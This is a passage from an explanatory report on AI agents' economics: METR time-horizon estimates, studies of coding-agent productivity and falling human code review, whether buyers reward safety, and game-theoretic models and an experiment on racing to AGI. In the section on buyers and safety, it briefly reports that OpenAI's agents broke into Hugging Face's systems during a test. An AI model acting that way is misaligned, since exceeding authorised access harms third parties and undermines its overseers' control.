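where *t* is the time a human expert needs, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the agent succeeds half the time. If β is 1, an agent with a horizon of 16 hours succeeds 80% of the time on four-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. A buyer who checks every result may be happy with the four-hour figure. A travel company that lets an agent spend customers' money overnight needs something closer to the ten-minute one. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

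The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not the agent's working time, which is usually several times shorter than the person's. It has risen quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates as 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The last estimate was very rough, ranging from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR (2026) had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and had to estimate the others.

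In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

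The agents did much worse at tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train agents by rewarding success, which is easy when a computer can tell whether a program runs but hard when nobody will know for a year whether a research direction was good.

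Agents also have much shorter time horizons on ordinary work. OpenAI has published data, most recently in *Research acceleration* (2026), on how often agents complete the tasks its own researchers give them, and Google has released similar figures. From these, Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons projected from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the project, and someone who already knows it may be up to ten times faster. The rest is presumably because real tasks are messier than METR's, which have clear instructions and a clear test of success. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research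 institute Epoch AI, and none met the institute's standard for its employees.

So the benchmark overstates how much work a company can hand over today. A forecast that treats a week-long horizon as a week of replaced labour will be badly wrong. But buyers already pay billions of dollars for agents that are dependable only for short stretches of real work, so demand exists even without agents that can run a project.

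Length also doesn't measure cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another test, in which METR looked for the budget at which an agent stops being better value than a person. The task was to speed up the training of a small language model. Human volunteers had needed about 16 hours for each one per cent of improvement, or about $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 each. The best were better value than people only up to about $3,300, and the weakest achieved nothing. These models were older than GPT-6 Astra, and the human figure is a rough estimate, but the pattern fits METR's earlier results, in which agents made small improvements cheaply and fell behind people as the budget grew.

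### What buyers get for their money

Programmers were the first large group to use agents heavily, and they leave detailed records of their work. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer proposes and colleagues review before adding them to the product. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, with colleagues whose AI use did not change as a control group.

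The company reached its target in the tenth month, when pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3. The announcement had little effect. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and doubled only after about nine months of use. The code changes also became larger, so people had not met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Some of the increase may have had other causes, since developers chose when to adopt the tools. The researchers' preferred estimate, which removes everything that affected the whole company in a given month, is a rise of 46%.

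In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier and measured the effect at each stage from writing code to releasing a product.

| Stage of production | Output with all AI coding tools, compared with none |
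|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (recorded batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

One study found that output doubled and the other that releases rose by only 30%, mostly because they stopped counting at different stages. Their results were closer for pull requests, which both measured. Demirer and colleagues found a rise to 2.5 times the baseline, and He and colleagues found a raw rise to 2.1 times. He and colleagues did not measure the value of the extra code. Demirer and colleagues tracked later stages and found that the increase shrank at each one. In four large app marketplaces, they found that the number of new apps had generally risen but total use of new apps had not.

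Their explanation is that people still do the later work. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at the next stage, on a scale where 0 means that it cannot replace it at all, and get 0.25. The effect of such a low number is easy to work out. Suppose that a finished product *Y* depends equally on code *A* and human effort *H*:

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The power of −3 follows from the estimate of 0.25, but the equal weights are only for illustration. *Y* starts at 1 when *A* and *H* are both 1. Doubling the code raises *Y* to 1.21, and unlimited code raises it to only 1.26. As in Gwern's argument about human checks, the more code AI writes, the more a company can gain by speeding up or removing the human work that follows.

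The company in the first study did that. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. This shift did not require anyone at the company to decide that human review was unimportant. Developers were not withdrawing faulty changes more often, so managers had little reason to restore the old level of review. But withdrawals catch bugs that show up quickly, and a security hole that nobody exploits for two years would not appear in these figures.

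Demirer and colleagues also come closest to separating the value of planning from the value of removing people. The developers they studied used three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests the next lines and leaves every choice to the developer, so it is tool AI. Supervised agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and unsupervised agents take an assignment and work alone. Autocomplete raised commits by 40%. Adding supervised agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding unsupervised agents brought it to 180%. Most of the gain therefore came with supervised agents, while unsupervised agents added about a sixth to what developers could already produce. The contrast is sharper for releases. Autocomplete raised them by 10% and supervised agents by 20%, which together make up almost all of the 30% total increase.

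By these numbers, planning is worth paying for, but in 2026 an unsupervised planner was worth only a little more than a supervised one. The comparison is imperfect because the agents ran on newer and better models than autocomplete did, so some of their lead came from general capability rather than planning. Unsupervised agents were also still new when the researchers measured them.

It is harder to say whether a company gets its money back. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $856 a month buys less than six hours of a programmer's time, which looks cheap for even half of the measured increase in code. If only the releases matter, and few people use them, it may not be cheap. But the study of app marketplaces leaves out software that businesses write for themselves, where much of the money goes.

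### The customers who do without the strongest models

Many buyers don't need the best planners. Maya Mikhailov, who runs Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won't Slow Adoption* that most business customers "aren't even using the state-of-the-art models to begin with". The article also cites the AI Index from Ramp, a business spending company, which found that the top 1% of businesses supply the vast majority of model developers' revenue from companies. Mikhailov's view is one executive's impression, and Ramp's customers may not be typical. But Anthropic's accounts also show some concentration, with its five largest customers bringing in about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

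This only slightly weakens the claim that firms will build planners. A few thousand rich customers can fund a product that most businesses ignore, and their number is growing. Financial Express reports that, as of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950. About 250 had brought in at least $10 million.

It matters more for how fast planners improve. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship whom PYMNTS also interviewed, argues that it makes economic sense to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it. If most customers are content with last year's model, developers have a reason to make it cheaper and sell more of it, but only a weak reason to train a stronger one.

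Developers' prices suggest that enough customers want the strongest models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cost $40 per million output tokens, while OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol cost $10 and Alibaba's Qwen4-Max $4.50, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Developers would be unlikely to keep selling the expensive models at four to nine times the price of the others if nobody found them worth it. Customers who wait for lower prices also help fund progress eventually, because good models get cheaper. Rijo reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5.

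Developers also have a reason to improve their planners that doesn't come from customers, and sales figures can't measure its strength. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi interprets the filing to mean that recursive self-improvement is the core of Anthropic's business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. A company that believes this would keep training stronger planners even if its customers were satisfied, because it most wants a planner that does AI research for its own staff.

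### Whether buyers reward safety

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society about as gradually as earlier technologies did. They argue that markets penalise products that their owners cannot control. For example, customers would abandon a booking agent that kept buying the wrong tickets. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, buyers already demand much of the safety that people worry about losing.

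The argument holds up well for everyday reliability. According to Digitalic, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to ask a question when the answer could change the result, and to wait for the user before important decisions. These behaviors make an agent safer. They also help sell it, because a wrong guess early in a long task can waste the hours of work that follow.

Demand is different for safeguards that protect other people. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2, it advertised that the model's safeguards blocked about 55% fewer legitimate requests than before. Customers evidently regard mistaken blocks as a defect. Anthropic also sells the same model, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. The price is the same, but only organisations that pass Anthropic's checks can buy it. Some buyers therefore want fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gives up sales by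 refusing those it has not verified.

Customers' reactions to accidents would be good evidence about demand. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Within weeks OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at its much higher price, which suggests it did not expect customers to leave. OpenAI does not publish quarterly accounts, so a modest loss of business would be hard to see. The customers' own systems had also not been harmed, and many may have reasonably concluded that a failed test had no bearing on the product they used.

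Thezvi's explanations for Anthropic's slower third quarter include several disappointing versions of Claude Opus, the quality of OpenAI's Astra, and problems with how Anthropic retained the data of customers who used Fable. The last explanation suggests that customers buy less when a product puts their own information at risk, but none of the explanations involves danger to anyone else.

The argument from control weakens further when harm is rare. Suppose an agent saves a business $10,000 a year but has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is also $10,000 a year, so society gains nothing from the agent on average. But a business worth $50 million can lose at most $50 million, however large the claims against it, so its own expected loss is only $50 a year. On purely commercial grounds, it would be foolish to pay even $100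 a year more for an agent without this flaw. The business is also unlikely to learn about the flaw from experience, because a company running a hundred such agents would expect to wait 10,000 years for the first disaster, and until then they would seem as well behaved as safe ones.

An agent that its owner fully controls can also do harm if the owner wants it to. Ben Colman, whose company Reality Defender detects AI-generated fakes, told PYMNTS that agents already file insurance claims, forge the supporting documents and pass the voice check on the follow-up call with no person involved. The market rewards obedience here too, since the agent does what the fraudster wants, and the insurer bears the cost.

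Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore covers failures that are frequent, visible and expensive for the buyer. It would extend to rare disasters only if somebody made the buyer or the developer pay for harm to outsiders. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that regulation shapes which uses of a technology the market rewards and punishes. If a law required the business in the example to insure against the full $10 billion, the business's expected cost would rise from $50 to $10,000, and it would immediately start looking for a safer agent. The insurer would then have to tell the two agents apart without a record of past disasters.

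## Economic models of racing and safety

Making an AI agent safer usually takes time, which a rival can use to get ahead. Economists and AI researchers have built mathematical models of this problem. Most concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the mental work people do. These models assume that somebody will build AGI, so they cover only how fast firms move and how much safety they give up.

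### A race between two firms

A made-up example contains most of what the models have in common. Two firms are developing the same planner, and each can be careful or fast. If there is no disaster, the firm that finishes first wins a prize worth *V* = 100 and the other gets nothing. A disaster destroys the prize and also costs each firm an amount *L*, whichever of them caused it. If *r* is the risk of disaster and *w* is a firm's chance of finishing first, the firm's expected payoff is

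(1 − r) · w · V − r · L

| The firm's choice | The rival's choice | Risk *r* | Chance *w* | Expected payoff | Payoff if *L* = 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 5% | 50% | 47.5 − 0.05*L* | 38.5 |
| Fast | Careful | 15% | 80% | 68 − 0.15*L* | 41 |
| Careful | Fast | 15% | 20% | 17 − 0.15*L* | −10 |
| Fast | Fast | 25% | 50% | 37.5 − 0.25*L* | −7.5 |

Whether the rival is careful or fast, going fast adds 20.5 to the expected prize and ten percentage points to the risk, which raises the expected loss by 0.1*L*. Going fast is therefore the better choice against either rival when *L* is below 205, and being careful is better when *L* is above 205.

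At *L* = 180, each firm does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and each expects to lose 7.5. If both were careful, each would expect to gain 38.5. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. The outcome in which both go fast is also a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither firm can gain by changing only its own choice.

A firm that expects to lose 7.5 by staying in the business would do worse by leaving, because leaving does not protect it from the disaster. Even if the rival, now alone, slowed down and ran only a 5% risk, the firm that left would expect to lose 0.05 × 180 = 9.

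### Why liability changes the game

*L* covers only what the firm loses, such as its assets and reputation. The public's losses are an externality, but liability makes the firm bear some of them, which increases *L*.

Suppose a new law raises *L* from 180 to 210. Each firm now prefers to be careful whatever its rival does, and each expects to gain 37, compared with an expected loss of 7.5 each when they raced. Both firms are better off under the stricter law because it restrains their rival too.

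However, liability deters a firm only up to the amount it can pay. In this example, *L* must exceed 205, more than twice the prize, to prevent racing. A firm that could lose at most 150 would therefore race under any liability law unless it also had to insure the full damage at a premium that reflected its own risk.

Everyday failures drive away customers, which raises *L* even without any law. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), fierce competition should therefore lead firms to spend a good deal on preventing many types of accident, but AI companies neglect research on rare catastrophes.

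### More teams, more enmity, more information

Real firms can choose from many levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each of *n* teams picks a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Each team also has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI, which works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The outcome of the race depends mostly on skill when *μ* is large and mostly on how much safety teams give up when *μ* is small.

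A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *s·e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

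s = μ / (e·n)

or at complete safety if that number is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
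| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Greater enmity between teams increases risk, as expected. More surprisingly, information about capabilities can also increase it, an effect called the curse of information. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to keep up. When everyone knows the ranking, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so risk is higher when the race is close. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites later work that found the opposite in most cases: revealing capabilities reduced risk unless the race was highly rivalrous and cutting corners nearly guaranteed victory.

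The high risks in the table depend heavily on the assumption that a team loses only the prize in a disaster. At full enmity, this makes a disaster exactly as bad for a team as coming second. If each team also lost an amount *L* in a disaster, measured in multiples of the prize, the same reasoning would give *s* = *μ*(1 + *L*)/(*e·n*) in the case without information. Two teams at full enmity would then choose complete safety once *L* reached 1, and five teams would do so once *L* reached 4.

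### Whether more competitors make it worse

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win in a larger field. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) finds instead that the danger is greatest with two competitors and that adding more reduces recklessness, at least when competitors value winning much less than survival.

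The two models differ on whose recklessness can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's can. A team in a field of ten wins one time in ten, so its corner-cutting is harmless nine times out of ten, which encourages it to cut more. Polborn assumes that any player who crosses an unknown danger threshold destroys everyone, win or lose. A player who loosens its restrictions beyond everybody else's therefore bears the full increase in risk, however many players there are. Meanwhile, the benefit of a small advantage among *N* players is proportional to (*N* − 1)/*N*², which falls from 0.25 for two players to 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten.

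Commercial agents resemble Polborn's case in one respect, since several firms sell them at once and a losing firm's product can also do harm. A race to build a single decisive system would be closer to Armstrong and colleagues' case.

Polborn also finds that every player ends up as reckless as the most reckless one. A player more cautious than its least careful rival reduces its own chance of winning without making the world safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match. Polborn's historical example is Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, who worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. At first Compton thought Nazi rule would be better than any chance of ending humanity. Later he was prepared to go ahead if the chance was below about three in a million. In Polborn's model, if one player changes its mind this way, all the players can become less cautious, even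 if the others still feel as Compton first did.

### Racing at a loss

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, when more firms share the same total resources, they devote more of the total to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous.

They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. The number depends on the conditions of the race. The two-firm game can show how it arises if *L* stays at 180, every firm goes fast, and each firm after the second adds another ten percentage points to the risk. With three firms, the risk is 35% and winning is worth 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 180 = 2. With four, the risk is 45% and winning is worth −26, so the critical number lies between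 three and four. But a firm that loses the four-way race expects −81, so each firm would still much rather win.

The reason, Dziuda says in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, where two of the three work, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita adds that companies may sincerely want regulation while they race, because common rules relieve the pressure to keep up. The firms in the liability example were in that position.

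In this model, a company that credibly commits to going slower should lead its competitors to slow down too. Such a commitment would not slow the rival in the two-firm game, because at *L* = 180 a firm facing a careful rival gets a payoff of 41 from going fast and only 38.5 from being careful. But that game allows only two speeds. When firms can adjust gradually, a rival under less pressure may move some of its resources back to safety. How much one company can achieve by setting an example therefore depends a great deal on whether firms can increase safety in small steps.

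Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a starker conclusion, that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on whether rivals race. Two players compete to release AGI first, at a cost *I*. With probability *π* the AGI is safe and the leader collects its value *V*. Otherwise it causes ruin, which costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

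Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: −(1 − π)D

The ruin term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Leading therefore beats following when *V* exceeds *I/π*, however large *D* is. But releasing AGI has a positive expected value for the leader only when *V* exceeds (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region".

If *I* = 10, *π* = 0.8 and *D* = 200, the players want to lead once AGI is worth more than 12.5, but releasing it is worthwhile in itself only above 62.5. At *V* = 50, the leader expects to lose 10 but releases it anyway, because the follower expects to lose 40. Doubling *D* leaves the first threshold at 12.5 and raises the second to 112.5, so a worse disaster widens the suicide region without deterring anyone from racing.

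Concern about safety can even speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, releasing first reduces its expected loss by a tenth of *D*, or 20. That is more than the cost of release, so this player would hurry to release an AGI with no commercial value. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium".

In the two-firm game, the size of the disaster mattered because going fast added ten percentage points to the risk. If the risk had been 15% whatever the firm did, *L* would have cancelled there too. Tan's result therefore depends on the belief that if one player holds back, the other will immediately release an equally dangerous system. Tan also assumes that *π* rises with time spent on safety research, so if the rival needed another year, waiting would reduce the risk and *D* would no longer cancel. Tan accepts much of this,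 and expects that a leader who could verify that its rival was far behind would stop to work on safety. Near the end of the race, verification could backfire, because a laggard that saw it was about to lose might release an unsafe system first.

One of the two ways Tan considers to close the region is a liability that only a firm releasing an unsafe system pays. It would have to reach 2*D* to account for both players' losses, and Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin as collateral. The proposal is more feasible than this suggests. Under the formula, the firm pays only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe, but Tan suggests that a firm should forfeit its deposit whenever it releases AGI without a safety certificate. If forfeiture is certain in that case, a deposit of 2(1 − *π*)*D* is enough, which is 80 instead of 400 in the example. That would be affordable for a serious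 but limited disaster, but not for global ruin.

The other way is to share the prize. In the example, promising the runner-up about 44% of *V* would be enough, and at 50% nobody would have a reason to hurry. Developers already share the prize to some extent in today's market for agents, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earn tens of billions of dollars a year from overlapping products. Tan's model therefore describes ordinary competition to sell agents poorly. It fits better if developers believe recursive self-improvement will soon give one of them a lead that nobody can close.

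### Cheap computing and safety

Governments can influence a race through the price of computing power, for instance by taxing or subsidising it. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If *X*ₚ goes to performance and *X*ₛ to safety, then

p = B · Xₚ^β

s = A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

where *p* is performance and *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster (*s* = 19 means a 95% chance of safety). The exponents *α* and *β* measure how well computing power buys safety and performance, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets stronger. A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

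If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, *s* changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With *α* and *β* both at 0.5, *s* improves by 19% when *θ* is 0.5 and declines by 16% when *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that, when developers are identical, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely exactly when *θ* is greater than *α/β*. In that case, a tax on chips would help if safety gets harder fast enough as systems become more capable, and would do harm otherwise.

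Many experiments have measured how performance grows with computing power, but far fewer have measured how safety does, so *θ* is largely guesswork. It may also differ between kinds of safety. Jensen and colleagues note that it could even be negative for products like self-driving cars, which hardly anyone would buy unless they were safe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that giving every firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, but in their model which happens depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number.

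A huge subsidy to one developer lets it win and be safe at the same time, and can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily low. But a subsidy to a developer who is only somewhat more safety-conscious than the others often makes things worse. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard with little capability does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a long lead makes the race safer. This conflicts with the aim of protecting customers by keeping the market evenly balanced.

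### Why the race may stop short of the bottom

In the unpublished article *AI races*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses a simple model of two laboratories racing to human-level AI to argue that companies are unlikely to reach an equilibrium with very little safety. He reasons that all parties would have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out or agreeing to publish their safety research.

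An online essay, *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, points out that others expect a race to the bottom partly because they assume the firm that spends more on capabilities always wins. But a firm that spends a little less may get lucky and win.

How much safety firms sacrifice depends heavily on how speed affects their chance of winning. Suppose that two firms each put a share *a* of their effort into speed and the rest into safety, that the winner's AI is safe with probability 1 − *a*, and that a firm benefits only if it wins and its AI is safe. If the faster firm always wins, a firm that is tied with its rival can double its chance of winning by becoming very slightly faster. Both therefore keep increasing *a* until *a* = 1 and disaster is certain. If instead a firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort spent on speed, becoming slightly faster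 raises that chance only slightly and makes the firm's own victory more dangerous. The firms then settle at *a* = 1/3. With *n* firms, they settle at *a* = (*n* − 1)/(2*n* − 1), so the risk stays below 50% however many firms compete.

Armstrong and colleagues' *μ* plays the same role. As *μ* approaches zero, differences in skill vanish, the least careful team is almost sure to win, and safety falls to zero. Ord is probably right that real races are not decided so mechanically, since AI research involves a lot of luck. But even if safety stays above zero, the equilibrium can still be terrible. In this example, a firm with no rival could put nearly all its effort into safety, whereas two competing firms run a one-in-three risk of disaster.

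### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, an essay that a philosophy teacher posted in August 2026 under the name ikaxas, disputes the common view that nobody can leave the AI race. In its model, two sides each decide whether to build superintelligent AI. If neither builds it, nothing happens. If only one builds it, that side loses control of the AI with probability *q*, in which case both sides lose *D*. Otherwise, that side gains *W* at the other side's expense. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

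If the rival is going to build, building is better by (1 − *q*)*W*, and *D* cancels just as it does for Tan. But if the rival holds back, building is worthwhile only when (1 − *q*)*W* is greater than *qD*, or

q < W / (W + D)

Above that level of risk, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate but can each catch a rabbit alone. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once *q* passes 10%. If doom is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Neither side would then want to break an agreement to pause if it was sure the other was keeping it.

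Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states and call the situation a trust dilemma. Even *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived risk exceeds the advantage of moving first, although countries might still race. Tan says the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues arises because they model the decision before the race begins, whereas Tan models a race in which each side already expects the other to go ahead. This difference also explains most of the disagreement between Tan and ikaxas, because in a stag hunt the right choice depends on what each side expects the other to do.

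A stag hunt also requires that a second racer add little to the danger created by the first. In the original two-firm game, each fast firm added ten percentage points of risk, so the two firms could never be stuck in a race that each would leave if the other did. If the first fast firm instead raises the risk from 5% to 15% and the second raises it only to 17%, going fast against a careful rival is still the better choice only when *L* is below 205, but against a fast rival it is now the better choice up to *L* = 1,225. Between those values, the firms may both be careful or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

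Ikaxas's argument has two weak points when applied to companies. First, a side that pauses loses nothing in the model, but a company that stops improving its agents loses sales. Second, both sides have to believe that the risk is high enough. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good and one side puts *q* at 2%, that side will build even if it trusts the other completely, and the other will then have to follow. The side that builds first is in the position of Polborn's most reckless player. Persuading the least worried developer may therefore help an agreement more than further alarming those who are already worried.

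Companies' behaviour does not show which game they are playing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do the same. The cities are certainly racing, but winning may not be in their interest. Laboratory experiments can at least show how people choose when the experimenter sets the payoffs.

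### What one person risks and what everyone risks

None of the models assumes that people are malicious. In AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), Grace explains why people with ordinary values might use or release AI that they believe could destroy humanity. In one example, a client can hire a human lawyer for $10,000 or an AI lawyer for $100. The client believes that such AI systems are slowly taking power away from people, and is unhappy about it. But using one for a single case adds almost nothing to that loss of power, and few people would give up $9,900 to avoid so small an effect.

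Another example is someone deciding whether to release the largest model yet, who thinks there is a 1% chance that it will be fatal to humanity. If they valued humanity's future ten times as much as their own career, they would sacrifice at most a tenth of their career to remove the risk. Calling off the project might set their career back by far more than that. If they also think somebody else will release a similar model anyway, the sacrifice seems to achieve nothing.

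Jones (2025) notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to one person. Across some 340 million Americans, that comes to $34 trillion. But even an executive who valued their own life at a billion dollars would value avoiding their own 1% risk at only $10 million. If that executive decided whether to run the risk, and stood to make more than $10 million from a successful release, they could find the gamble attractive even while fully believing in the danger.

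Jones then asks how much society should spend on reducing the risk, given that people will develop AI anyway. In the main case, Jones assumes that AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction within about a decade, that spending can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, or more than $13,000 a year for each American. When Jones ran the model with many random combinations of assumptions, the average answer was above 8% of GDP, and at least 1% was justified in most cases. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a death rate of about 0.3%.

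These sums leave out future generations, so they may well be too low. They could also be too high, since nobody knows how much safety a trillion dollars would buy. In Jones's model, the right amount to spend can be zero if the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it.

AI also benefits people outside the firms that develop it. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes. A cancer patient might reasonably want faster AI development than a healthy twenty-year-old does. A developer has a commercial reason to consider the patient, who may one day pay for a treatment, but none to consider the risk to the twenty-year-old unless liability or regulation creates one.

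## Experiments on racing under risk

The race models assume that firms work out their payoffs and choose accordingly. Experiments can test whether people do this, at least for small sums of money. Most relevant experiments involve lotteries or patents, but a recent one lets players trade safety for speed in an imaginary AI race.

### A race for a two-pound prize

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up strangers online and had each run an imaginary company. In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development without knowing what the other would do. A Safe move took the company one step forward, and an Unsafe move took it one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid 1.4 units more, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth on, each had a 20% chance of being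 the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

A setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in the race. Its probability was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by a cap, which was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With the 60% cap, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds ran a 30% risk. Only the winner could suffer a setback, unless the players tied, in which case both could. The loser kept the pay from each round, however many Unsafe moves they had made.

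For players who never change their choice, the expected earnings over an average race are:

| The player always chooses | The rival always chooses | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

If players must choose Safe every round or Unsafe every round, Unsafe earns more against either type of rival when the risk of a setback is capped at 10%. With the higher caps, each player does best by matching the other, as in a stag hunt. But real players could mix their moves, and a single Unsafe move was enough to win a nine-round race outright against someone who always chose Safe. Even with the 90% cap, that move carried only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

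### Two predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. Their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions made from the second round onward by 338 players in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, the researchers publicly registered their predictions. They expected players to choose Safe more often with the 90% cap than with the 60% cap, but players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions. The groups were large enough that a difference of ten percentage points would probably have shown up. The researchers also expected a player's attitude to risk to matter, which they measured by having each player first pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. The choice of gamble did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe.

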